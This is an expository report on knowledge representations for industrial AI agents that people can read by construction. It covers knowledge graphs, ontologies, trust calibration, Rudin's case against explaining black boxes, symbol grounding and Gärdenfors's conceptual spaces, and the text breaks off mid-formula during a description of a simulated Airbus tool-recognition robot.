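# Inherently interpretable knowledge representations for AI agents that work alongside people in industry

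## Knowledge representation, explanation and trust: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts or advises on them. Its knowledge representation is the form in which it stores what it knows so that it can reason with it. People can read some of these forms, such as named properties, logical statements, task plans and rules. An agent is *interpretable by construction* (also called "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable) when it works with a representation that people can read, so nobody has to build a second model to explain the first. Galetić and Nottle (2022), in *Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent*, argue from work at Airbus that knowledge in a readable form makes an agent in a factory more trustworthy and easier to certify. A further hope is that workers who can read what the agent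 knows will trust it to the right degree.

Three kinds of agent illustrate the idea. A *cobot*, a robot designed to share a workspace with people, hands tools to a fitter on an assembly line. It has to tell a drill from a riveter of the same size and colour, keep track of which assembly step comes next, and register that the fitter's hands are full. An inspection assistant examines aircraft components alongside an inspector and marks suspected cracks. Its objects are parts and defects, its task follows a procedure with limits on acceptable wear, and the person it works with is accountable for the verdict. An adviser in a control room monitors a plant's readings and recommends that the operator open a valve or slow a pump. It needs a model of the plant's tanks, pumps and sensors, along with its operating procedures, and it has to allow for an operator who is already dealing with two alarms.

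All these things exist outside the agent, while its reasoning happens inside. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, therefore describe a representation first of all as a surrogate, a stand-in that lets a program work out consequences without acting on the real thing. Every stand-in leaves something out, so they argue that an agent that reasons long and broadly enough about the physical world will reach false conclusions even if each step of its logic is valid. This is also true when the representation is readable, but people then have a chance to find the false statement.

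### One fact in three forms

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as a network. It holds the fact that drills make holes as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, (drill, makes, hole), in which "drill" and "hole" are nodes and "makes" is the label on the edge between them. The survey *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives the general notation as ⟨h, r, t⟩, for head, relation and tail. The definition of a knowledge graph remains contentious, as Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues note in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020). Their own definition is broad and covers any graph of data intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. Practitioners whose definitions are collected in *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) add that a knowledge graph should help both humans and machines understand what the data mean. These definitions don't establish how well a fitter, for example, would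 understand such a graph.

The fact can be written as the if-then rule "IF x is a drill, THEN x can make a hole." The triple links two words and leaves it unclear whether the statement holds of every drill or of drills in general. Because the rule uses the variable x, it applies to any object that the agent has classified as a drill, including one it meets for the first time. Hogan and colleagues similarly explain that an edge is enough for a simple statement, such as that Santiago is the capital of Chile, but that a statement about all members of a class, such as that all capitals are cities, needs a rule or an ontology.

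In a neural network the fact has no place of its own. Suppose that the last layer of a network computes a score for "makes holes":

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are numbers that earlier layers have computed from a camera image, and the w's are weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in all the layers until pictures of drills score high and pictures of hammers score low. The trained network behaves as though it held the fact, but no single weight expresses it. The weights in the earlier layers are also used to recognize every other tool, so an engineer cannot correct only what the network has learned about drills. Galetić and Nottle describe this as an old dilemma: networks learn well from regularities in data but leave knowledge that is hard to interpret, while symbols are easy to interpret and combine but give a poor account of how an agent acquires a concept.

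A *symbol* is a mark that stands for something and that a program handles by its form alone. The word "drill" in the triple and the rule is a symbol. If "G0417" replaced it throughout, the program would run exactly as before, but the fitter could no longer tell what the symbol meant. Hogan and colleagues describe an interpretation as a mapping from the nodes of a graph to entities, and the formal semantics does not require the node "Santiago" to stand for the city. Somebody therefore has to link the symbol "drill" to the sensor readings that should make it apply, and this link is the symbol's *grounding*. If the grounding is faulty, the cobot can hand over a riveter even though its stored knowledge is still readable.

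An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with logical rules about how they combine. A small one for the cobot might include the rules that every drill is a hand tool, that every hand tool has a storage place, and that nothing is both a drill and a riveter. If the agent classifies object 7 as a drill, a reasoning program can infer that it has a storage place, even though nobody entered that fact. The program can also report a contradiction if the vision system also labels the object a riveter.

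Ontologies are conventions, and people can misread them. In an example from Hogan and colleagues, one ontology may define an "event" as having exactly one venue and another may allow several, and neither is the correct one. Gruber, in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, explains that the definitions in an ontology pair each name with a text for human readers and formal axioms that constrain the name's use. The program reasons from the axioms, so if an engineer revises the text but not the axioms, people will read the new definition while the agent still uses the old one.

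A knowledge graph also needs a convention for interpreting missing statements. Suppose the cobot's graph contains no statement that a person is standing in its work cell. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that does not follow from the graph counts as false, so the cobot may conclude that the cell is empty. Under the *open-world assumption*, which the widely adopted Web Ontology Language makes, the question stays undecided. The stored facts are the same in both cases, so a worker could not tell from them alone which assumption applies.

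### Explaining afterwards and being readable from the start

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, usually because the model that made the decision is a black box. LIME varies an input slightly many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that holds near that one case. SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A saliency map colours the pixels of an image according to how strongly each affects the output. LIME and SHAP need only query the model, as Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, a paper with a case study in aircraft maintenance. They are therefore easy to apply to almost any model, but they describe its behaviour from outside.

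A robot that explains itself through a large language model raises the same difficulty. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that these explanations can be convincing without reflecting the internal reasoning. Such an explanation has low *faithfulness*, which is the degree to which the account people see is what actually produced the decision.

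Cabour and colleagues list regression models, Bayesian models and decision trees as interpretable by construction "to some extent". They think such models can give more faithful interpretations but note that more complex models have outperformed them. How much this trade-off matters is disputed. Cabour and colleagues also recall the expert systems of earlier decades, which reasoned largely from hand-written knowledge. Users found the reasoning opaque, and some misused or rejected the systems. Deep networks are harder to understand than if-then rules, but this history suggests that a rule base can be hard to understand even when each rule is readable.

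A readable representation also differs from a published algorithm, and Galetić and Nottle explicitly say that intrinsic explainability is not the same as algorithmic transparency. If a manufacturer published a network's architecture, training code and weights, outsiders could reproduce every calculation and still be unable to say what the network has stored about drills. Another manufacturer could keep its reasoning software secret but let the fitter browse the cobot's facts about tools in plain words.

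Neither kind of openness is enough to predict what the agent will do. Davis and colleagues argue that representation and reasoning are intertwined, because a purely declarative statement does not indicate how a program should reason with it. The example of the empty work cell shows how much the method of reasoning can affect the result. A cobot could also keep a readable knowledge graph for its reports while a separate neural controller picks the tool without using the graph. Whether people can read a representation and whether the agent uses it to make decisions therefore need separate evidence.

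### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A third question is whether the representation leads workers to act more wisely, and answering it requires terms from the study of human behaviour. The standard ones come from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). *Trust* is an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning whether people follow, check or override the agent's output. *Trustworthiness*, in this usage, is the machine's actual capability.

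An operator's attitude towards automation does not always match their behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Another may trust the controller moderately but prefer manual control because they have more confidence in their own skill. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from reliance alone, or predict reliance from a questionnaire about trust.

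*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capability and leads to misuse, while undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it and leads to disuse. As a small example of overtrust, a cobot might pass a fitter the right drill bit forty times in a row, so he takes the next one without looking, and it is a size too large. The documented cases of overtrust in Lee and See's review come from transport. In one, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The review does include an industrial case of undertrust, from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork in the 1980s, in which paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of their potential benefit.

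Calibration requires more than trust that is correct on average. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a cobot might recognise hand tools almost without error but often confuse cartridges of sealant. A fitter who trusts it fairly well for both tasks will waste time checking the tools and miss sealant mix-ups.

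Readable knowledge could plausibly help here. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A legible representation supplies information about process. It might show the fitter that the cobot tells cartridges apart only by shape, and therefore which of its choices to double-check. The review recommends showing operators intermediate results in a form they can understand, and simplifying the algorithms where possible. It also accepts that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can judge it more accurately.

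Its first piece of design advice is to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". A display that makes every worker trust the agent more does harm wherever the agent is wrong. Studies that report only a rise in trust therefore give little evidence about whether that trust is well calibrated.

### Who has to read it

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should specify to whom. They distinguish six roles around a machine learning system: those who create it, operate it, make decisions with its help, are subject to those decisions, supplied the data, or examine it. In industry three readers matter most, and Galetić and Nottle distinguish them partly by how much time they have.

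To find faults and improve performance, the developer needs explanations of individual outputs and access to the system's internal workings. If the cobot classifies a torque wrench as a hammer, for example, the developer needs to be able to find the triple that caused the error.

The certifier, an examiner in the scheme of Tomsett and colleagues, may have weeks to understand the agent before approving it for use. A certifier can read an ontology from end to end and explore what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. After an accident, an investigator also needs a record of the decision and the explanation that held at the time. If the system has to regenerate that explanation later, the result should be identical to the original, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that keeps learning.

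A fitter has only seconds to decide whether to take a tool that a cobot holds out to him, which puts him in much the same position as the hurried pilot reading an explanation in Galetić and Nottle's paper. He often fills several of the six roles at once, since he operates the cobot, decides whether to take the tool, and has his hands in the cobot's path. He can't use an ontology of ten thousand statements at that moment. He needs the one statement that bears on this tool and this step, and Cabour and colleagues advise showing users only information relevant to the task, to avoid overloading them. A representation can therefore be fully interpretable to the certifier but not, in practice, to the person beside the robot.

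Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed people who build such systems and, in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, arrived at a similar division into model builders, breakers and consumers. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists confuse what people know with what they need, and that they treat roles as fixed. The objection holds on a shop floor, where a maintenance technician who has to get a stalled cobot moving is a worker by job title but needs what a developer needs, without having the developer's training.

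These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments can establish what follows from a design, for example that an agent with no separate explainer cannot have an explainer that misdescribes it, but they cannot establish how well the design performs. Simulations and laboratory demonstrations show that such an agent can be built and that it gives readable accounts in the situations its builders chose. Tests of learned models can assess faithfulness by measuring whether a system meant to decide through named concepts decides through them alone. Researchers need controlled experiments with people to find out whether legibility changes reliance, and whether it does so for the better. Observation and surveys in plants can show whether an effect persists despite noise, shift work and habit, though they seldom isolate its cause. The requirements of regulators and certifiers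 are evidence of what those institutions will accept, which may be more or less than workers' safety requires.

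## Theoretical arguments for and against building interpretability in

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for replacing post-hoc explanations with interpretable models. Her examples come mainly from criminal justice and medicine, where one wrong output can cost somebody their freedom or their health. By an explanation she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. Her reasoning has five steps:

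1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation alone and discard the black box.
2. Anyone who still needs the black box therefore has an explanation that is wrong for some inputs.
3. The user does not know which inputs these are. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user has no firm ground for trusting any particular one.
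4. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no second model to disagree with it.
5. Where the stakes are high, developers should use an interpretable model, provided that one exists with about the same accuracy.

An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. Similarly, if every drill in a workshop has a yellow handle, an engineer who fits a post-hoc model to a cobot's choices might conclude that the cobot uses colour when it actually uses shape.

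The first step applies only to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. Suppose an engineer removes a shadow from a photograph of a turbine blade, runs the network again, and sees the result change from "crack" to "no crack". The shadow made the difference in that photograph, whatever the network does with others. Rudin answers that such accounts leave out too much. She shows that two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog look almost the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps show where the network found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence. She also argues that people can't easily combine a black box's output with facts that are missing from its data. For example, an inspector who knows that a blade has just been polished can't tell how much that should change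 the result.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin's conclusion depends on its condition about accuracy. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, but she makes this claim chiefly for structured data whose features are already meaningful, such as a patient's age or a cable's installation date. One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because her team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found also used few features.

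Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence because it doesn't test a simple learned model against a complex one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the learning algorithm CORELS produced three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, so most of the 130 factors may be unnecessary.

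CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. Keeping the model short can therefore reduce its accuracy, and the designer decides how much accuracy to give up. It also takes more computing time, because the search is hard. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that methods that aim for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

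Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. The *Rashomon set* of a dataset contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one. Finite data often allow many different models to do about equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a conjecture, and a plant engineer cannot tell in advance whether it holds for the plant's data. Even if it does, equally accurate interpretable models can look quite different when plotted, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out, so two readable models of tool wear could give an engineer different ideas about what wears the tools out.

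Direct comparisons give mixed results. Many involve additive models, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern additive model, so an engineer can plot each term and see what it contributes. *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on a competing model, lists the results of 99 methods on the 51 datasets of a benchmark called TabArena. On average, the best method for each dataset would reduce the error of the best EBM by 20.6%. The average reduction would be 17.1% for LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees and is hard to read, and 4.4% for the leading method, Kumo-Tabular. On the 13 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the figures for the three methods were 16.4%, 10.6% and 0.7%, respectively.

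Interpretable models are on average modestly less accurate than boosted trees, which Rudin had in mind in 2018, but considerably less accurate than the best methods of 2026. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several inputs in combination, but remain competitive on small datasets. Tool wear that depends jointly on speed, material and coolant would be a difficult case. A particular task may still have a good interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises most work on explaining black boxes for never considering whether one exists, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring the gain from each added complication.

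Interpretability is harder to build in for raw images, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin describes neural networks with an added *prototype layer*, which during training selects parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network compares parts of it with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The viewer can see which parts matched, and the classification is calculated from those matches. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks from which her collaborators built them.

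That report comes from the group that developed the method, and its example is bird identification. Success at identifying birds doesn't establish that the method would work for cracks in metal. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the viewer sees that two patches match but not in what respect. An inspector might assume that two cracks match in shape when the network has matched them by lighting. With images, then, building interpretability in may preserve accuracy, but it makes only the last stage of the decision readable.

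### Symbols as a common language

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) makes a separate argument that machines should be able to communicate in symbols that already mean something to the people they work with. Without shared symbols, people and machines could exchange raw data such as annotated images, videos and recorded movements, but Kambhampati and colleagues expect this to overload people in tasks with many steps. People could instead learn to understand the machine's internal representations, but the researchers consider that a poor future to design for ourselves. Shared symbols would help with instructions as well as explanations. A cobot that can report that sealant is wet can also accept the instruction never to drill near wet sealant, which a fitter could hardly convey by choosing between video clips.

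In the first of the proposal's three phases, developers build a vocabulary, drawing on users, technical documents or databases that several systems share. They can't simply reuse the abstractions a learning system has formed, since these may make no sense to people.

They then ground the vocabulary. For "wet sealant", they might collect photographs that fitters have labelled as wet or dry and train a classifier on them. The classifier should apply the word as the users do, so if fitters call sealant wet until it stops being tacky, the classifier should too. Existing labelled datasets are good enough for everyday objects, but a specialised trade usually needs its own.

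The last phase extends the vocabulary, because the initial list is almost certain to have gaps. When one of the group's systems fails to find an explanation, it treats the failure as a sign that a concept is missing. A system could then highlight the part of an image that influenced its decision and ask the user to name what it shows. If the system relies on a concept that people lack, it may have to teach them the concept. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) adopts the idea of a symbolic common language in its own framework, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

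In Kambhampati and colleagues' design, the agent's internal models make every decision, and the system learns to approximate them in these symbols from samples of their behaviour. If a user asks why the agent rejected a plan, the system estimates which precondition the plan would have violated and states it in the user's vocabulary, with a level of uncertainty. This explanation is readable but post hoc, so Rudin's objection applies to it. Their argument supports giving an agent a readable language, but it leaves open whether the agent should also reason in that language.

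*Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, describes agents whose reasoning people can read. In a demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle look for a man's lost keys. The search plan requires them to know what the object is, what it looks like and where he last saw it. The vehicle knows only that it is looking for keys, so it asks about the rest, while a panel displays its reasoning in English. The vehicle reasons in a formal language, so the panel is only as faithful as the translation. Learned components control movement and low-level perception, and the agents do not explain how these work. Nirenburg and colleagues think it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm. That is reasonable for the arm, but the readable reasoning also depends on the unexplained perception, so any mistake in matching what the sensors detect to a concept carries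 over into the reasoning.

### Objections to readable knowledge

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) denies that rules, decision trees and linear models are interpretable in themselves. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each part makes intuitive sense. A rule base of ten thousand plain sentences may be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it, and a compact neural network could be more transparent in that respect. Interpretability also depends on how much of the model the reader has to follow. In a decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no tests, a technician could trace one decision through its twenty tests, but a certifier could not review every end point, since there can be 2²⁰, or about a million.

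Rudin agrees that size matters, which is why CORELS penalizes every rule. She says that less careful methods may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate, and that even a large logical model can sometimes give a short explanation of each case. These replies work for simple enough tasks, but they help less in a factory with thousands of parts and exceptions, or where engineers keep adding rules once the system is in use.

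Individual parts of a model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The model uses exactly the weight it shows for vaccination, but readers would be wrong to take that weight as a fact about vaccines.

Drew McDermott raised an older objection in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). If a programmer names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", both readers and the programmer may believe that the program understands something, although the name doesn't affect what the program does. McDermott called such names *wishful mnemonics*. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that the program understands.

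Replacing "drill" with a code, as in the earlier example of "G0417", can likewise show how much a cobot's graph holds about drills. Almost nothing connects the code with drills if the graph contains only one triple about the object, but many rules about where it belongs, which steps need it and what it can't be make its role at least recognisable. Words like "safe" are more dangerous than "drill" because a worker may take "safe to approach" to cover every hazard when the program checks only that the gripper has stopped. The remedy is to let people inspect what the program checks before applying a label, and to choose labels that imply no more than that.

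Even a dense web of rules connects symbols only with other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that he compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, and asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not just for the people who read them. The problem is related to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man produces correct Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating characters he doesn't understand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad directed his at symbolic AI and believed that combining it with neural networks could solve the problem.

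*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem. *Iconic representations* are analogue copies of sensory input, which let a system judge how alike two inputs are. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that identify a category. These ground a set of elementary symbols, which the system can combine to build all others. A cobot might learn "drill" and "battery" from camera images and then define a cordless drill as a drill with a battery, without needing pictures of one.

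Philosophers still disagree about whether anything like this produces real meaning, and *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) considers several narrower versions of the question. An agent can be useful in a factory before the question is settled, because the fitter already knows what "drill" means and needs only an agent that applies the word to drills, which engineers can test. Kambhampati and colleagues call any learned grounding "noisy at best", so mistakes will remain, and an explanation that uses more symbols is more likely to contain one. If an explanation uses three symbols, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are correct in 0.95³ of cases, or about 86%. Roughly one explanation in seven would then contain a false statement, even though the agent had reported its reasoning accurately.

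William Clancey's objection, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), is that even correct rules can leave out the reasons behind them. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to advise physicians on bacterial infections. When a physician asked why it was requesting information, it displayed the rule it was using. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but the rule didn't include this reason. A physician who didn't know it could see that the rule had been applied but could not judge whether a life-threatening infection justified an exception. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism. The age check was meant to avoid asking the question about children, but in the displayed rule it looked like a medical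 criterion.

Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and MYCIN's traces showed only how the model worked. Designers can store the reasons for the rules alongside them, as Clancey wanted. However, this gives people more to read, and the added text can stop matching the rules, just as an ontology's written definitions can stop matching its axioms.

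Experts can sometimes supply the missing reasons. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A physician who could see that association would have good reason not to use it when deciding whom to treat first. Likewise, an operator might object to a learned rule that strongly vibrating pumps rarely fail if they knew that mechanics always attend to those pumps first.

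### Four conditions for a readable account

Together, these arguments suggest four conditions under which a readable representation gives someone a true and usable account of a decision. The list is this report's own synthesis and does not appear in the sources above.

1. The reader shares the vocabulary. The symbols must mean to the reader what they mean in the agent's reasoning, as Kambhampati and colleagues intend and as McDermott's misleading labels do not.
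2. The agent computes the decision from what it shows. This is Rudin's requirement of faithfulness.
3. The whole is small enough to follow. Lipton's objection makes this depend on the reader and the time available.
4. The symbols are reliably grounded. This is the practical part of Harnad's problem.

Each of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a cobot offers a fitter a tool and displays the message "Step 14 needs a countersink. This is a countersink." The fitter may be a trainee who thinks a countersink is a drill bit for deep holes, when in fact it widens the mouth of a hole so that a screw sits flush. Or the message may be clear and correct, but a separate neural controller chose the tool by its position on the rack, so the message and the choice will stop matching as soon as somebody rearranges the rack. A subtler form of this problem occurs in some learned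 models, where the number that represents a named concept also carries information the name does not cover. Or the cobot may derive the need for a countersink from 300 rules about materials and fasteners and display them all, but the fitter has four seconds to read them. Finally, the reasoning may be short, familiar and faithful, but the camera has mistaken a reamer for a countersink.

Meeting one condition more fully can make another harder to meet. A larger vocabulary lets the agent express more of its reasons, but it also gives people more to read and engineers more symbols to ground. An agent that meets all four conditions can still follow a bad rule. Physicians using MYCIN, for example, could have discovered such a rule only from their own medical knowledge.

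Argument alone cannot settle whether workers understand an inherently interpretable agent better or rely on it more wisely, yet some of the arguments depend on assumptions about people. Rudin supports sparse models by citing research that people can handle about seven items at once, but this doesn't establish that a fitter given five rules will notice a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues assert, without testing it, that raw data would overload people. Nirenburg and colleagues expect explanations to earn users' trust, but their demonstration did not include a user trial. Lipton observes that people may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose.

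Two capable partners also may not work well together. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. The experiments did not single out agents with readable knowledge, so they do not show whether a fitter or an inspector would do better with such an agent.

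## A simulated demonstration: recognising tools in a conceptual space

Galetić and Nottle tested their proposal on a simulated robot that names the objects it sees, such as hammers and screwdrivers. The robot stores its knowledge as a *conceptual space*, a geometric representation in which objects are points, concepts are regions, and the axes are properties such as size and colour. To classify an object, the software compares the object's properties with those typical of each kind of tool. People can therefore use the numbers behind an answer to explain it, provided that they understand the properties and the values are correct.

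### Gärdenfors's theory

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors set out the theory in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). It starts from *quality dimensions*, which are ways in which two things can be alike or different, such as weight, temperature, pitch and hue. Dimensions that belong together form a *domain*, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. A property such as "red" is a region within one domain, while a concept such as "apple" combines regions from several, including colour, shape and taste.

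Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces*, gave the theory an exact form and published software for it. They measure distance in a straight line within each domain and then add up the distances from all the domains. Suppose that two tools differ by 0.3 in hue and 0.4 in brightness, on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving weights aside, the distance between their colours is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If they also differ by 0.2 in length, the total distance is 0.7. Similarity decreases with distance:

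similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how fast similarity decreases. With c = 1, the two tools have a similarity of about 0.50, while identical tools have a similarity of 1.

Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories are *convex*, which means that if two objects belong to a category, so does everything between them. If a 1.4 kg tool and a 1.8 kg tool both count as drills, then a 1.6 kg tool that is otherwise the same must count as one too. Convexity helps an agent learn a category from a few examples and helps people predict how the agent will classify a new object.

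*Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) explains that the criterion requires only that the regions be convex in some suitable space, so a lot depends on the choice of dimensions. On a hue scale from 0 to 360 degrees, for example, reds lie at both ends, so the point halfway between a red at 10 degrees and a red at 350 degrees is cyan, at 180 degrees. If the scale is a circle, the two reds are neighbours and the point halfway between them is also red. Galetić and Nottle therefore note that polar coordinates can suit colour better than straight axes.

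A *prototype* is the most typical member of a category. Given a prototype for each category, software can assign every other point in the space to the nearest one, which divides the space into cells. This division is a *Voronoi tessellation*, and with straight-line distance its cells are always convex. Suppose the only dimension is weight and the prototypes are a screwdriver of 0.2 kg, a drill of 1.6 kg and a riveter of 2.4 kg. The boundaries fall halfway between neighbours, at 0.9 kg and 2.0 kg, so a tool of 1.9 kg counts as a drill. If an engineer adds an impact wrench with a prototype of 2.0 kg, the boundary with drills moves to 1.8 kg and the same tool counts as an impact wrench. Adding a concept can therefore change how the agent classifies objects it has already classified, but an engineer can work out in advance which ones will change.

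### Between symbols and neural networks

Bechberger and Kühnberger present conceptual spaces as a layer between symbols and the processing of raw sensor data. In a cobot, a neural network or simpler program would turn the camera image into values for length, hue and so on. These values place the object at a point in the space. The region around that point has a name, such as "drill", which the cobot can use in its rules. The region grounds the symbol by specifying which measurements make the word apply.

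Galetić and Nottle call the space an interpretable "checkpoint" between the two levels. It lets developers separate two kinds of fault. If a cobot mistakes a riveter for a drill, a developer can first check the measured values. A length of 30 cm for a 20 cm tool indicates a problem with the sensor or the detector. If the values are right, the error must lie in the concept's region or the classification method. An ordinary image classifier has no such intermediate result to check.

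A conceptual space also differs from a word embedding in its dimensions. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it, and *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* calls the dimensions of embeddings "essentially meaningless". Galetić and Nottle point out that embeddings can also fail to separate similarity from relatedness. An aeroplane is similar to a rocket but only related to a pilot, yet both pairs may be close together in an embedding. The difference matters to a fitter, who may accept one drill in place of another but not a drill bit in place of a drill.

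Regions can also support some of the reasoning that people do with symbols. In Bechberger and Kühnberger's software, the overlap of the regions for "green" and "banana" gives the concept of a green banana. The region for "Granny Smith" lies inside the one for "apple", so the software can infer that a Granny Smith is a kind of apple. Implication can also be partial. If three quarters of the "apple" region lay inside "red", the statement that apples are red would be true to the degree 0.75. This is more flexible than a rule that either applies or doesn't, but readers have to interpret the number as well as the statement.

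The theory does not guarantee that people can interpret the space. Gärdenfors's dimensions come before language, and Galetić and Nottle accept that some have no ready name, especially for abstract concepts such as love or strength. They therefore claim interpretability only where the properties are "languageable", meaning that people can put them into words. Even a dimension with a name can be hard to interpret. *Towards a Robot Perception Specification Language* (2014), an earlier use of the theory in robotics, defines a box by its height, width and length and describes its colour by amounts of red, green and blue. A fitter can picture a box 30 cm high but would struggle to picture a colour with 140 parts red, 90 green and 40 blue. Galetić and Nottle use hue, saturation and brightness, which are closer to how people describe colours.

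### How the Airbus system classifies an object

The demonstration runs in Webots, an open-source robot simulator. A small wheeled robot called an e-puck moves through a virtual room, carrying a camera and a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light. Galetić and Nottle began with idealised objects, such as a red cube and a green ball, and later built a manufacturing scene with more realistic ones, including a hammer and a screwdriver. They attached properties such as a stripy texture to the objects so that the simulator could supply the true property values along with the correct labels.

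When an object comes into view, the robot's controller sends the camera image and the object's true properties to the classification software, which applies several property detectors. The colour detector finds the dominant colour in the image. The shape detector, which builds on work by Bechberger, reduces the outline to a few numbers, and a depth camera measures size. The system detects texture with *concept activation vectors*. To make one for "stripy", an engineer runs striped and unstriped images through a trained neural network and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates them. The further a new image lies in that direction, the stripier it is likely to be.

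The system also needs information about what people do with each tool, which it takes from ConceptNet. This public graph of general knowledge combines existing resources such as Wiktionary with contributions from volunteers. It has about 8 million nodes and 21 million edges but only 36 kinds of relation, including UsedFor.

The system learns a *membership function* μ for each property of each concept from labelled examples. The function gives a value between 0 and 1 for how typical a measurement is of that concept. If most drills in the training data weigh about 1.6 kg, a weight of 1.6 kg has a membership near 1 and a weight of 5 kg near 0. An object may be typical of a concept in one property but not in another. In Galetić and Nottle's example, a dolphin is a typical fish in its shape but not in how it reproduces.

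Each property also has a weight w, which says how much it matters to the concept. The object's overall *typicality* for a concept is

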